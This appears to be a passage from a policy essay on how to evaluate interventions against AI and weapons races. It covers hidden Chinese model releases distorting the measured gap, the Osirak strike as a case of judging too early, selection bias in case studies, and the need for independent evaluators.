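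Secrecy can make a failed intervention look like a success. If American pressure leads Chinese laboratories to stop publishing their best models, public tests will show a wider gap between American and Chinese models even if the real gap has not changed. An evaluator should treat missing data as a possible effect of the intervention and give a range for the gap. For example, if the best published Chinese model is nine months behind, and Chinese companies may be holding back models for up to six months, the real gap could be from three to nine months.

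Evaluators also tend to judge too early, often because they need an answer before a budget or an election. A year after Israel's strike on Osirak, it was clear that the reactor had been destroyed, but Iraq's secret programme that followed became widely known only ten years after the strike. Waiting makes it harder to separate the intervention's effects from other causes, and a government can't leave a harmful policy in place for a decade while it collects evidence. An early review should therefore cover early steps in the causal chain, such as new budgets and changes in who runs a programme, and leave claims about the risk of a race for later.

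Famous cases make a poor sample because people remember dramatic attacks like Osirak and Stuxnet but rarely discuss those that governments considered and abandoned. Fuhrmann and Kreps partly avoided this problem by including attacks that states had seriously considered, although such plans are easier to find in countries that open their archives. A study of embargoes should likewise include products that officials nearly restricted.

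The body that ran a programme should not be the only one to judge it. GAO, for example, found serious faults in the US Energy Department's count of the jobs it had created for former Soviet weapons scientists. Outside evaluators need access to the original records and the freedom to publish unwelcome results. The government should appoint them before the programme starts so that they can collect baseline figures. Outside evaluators may also be biased. A think tank that recommended an embargo, for instance, is unlikely to be neutral about whether it worked. If the records are too sensitive to publish, two teams with opposing views could examine them separately and report where they disagree.
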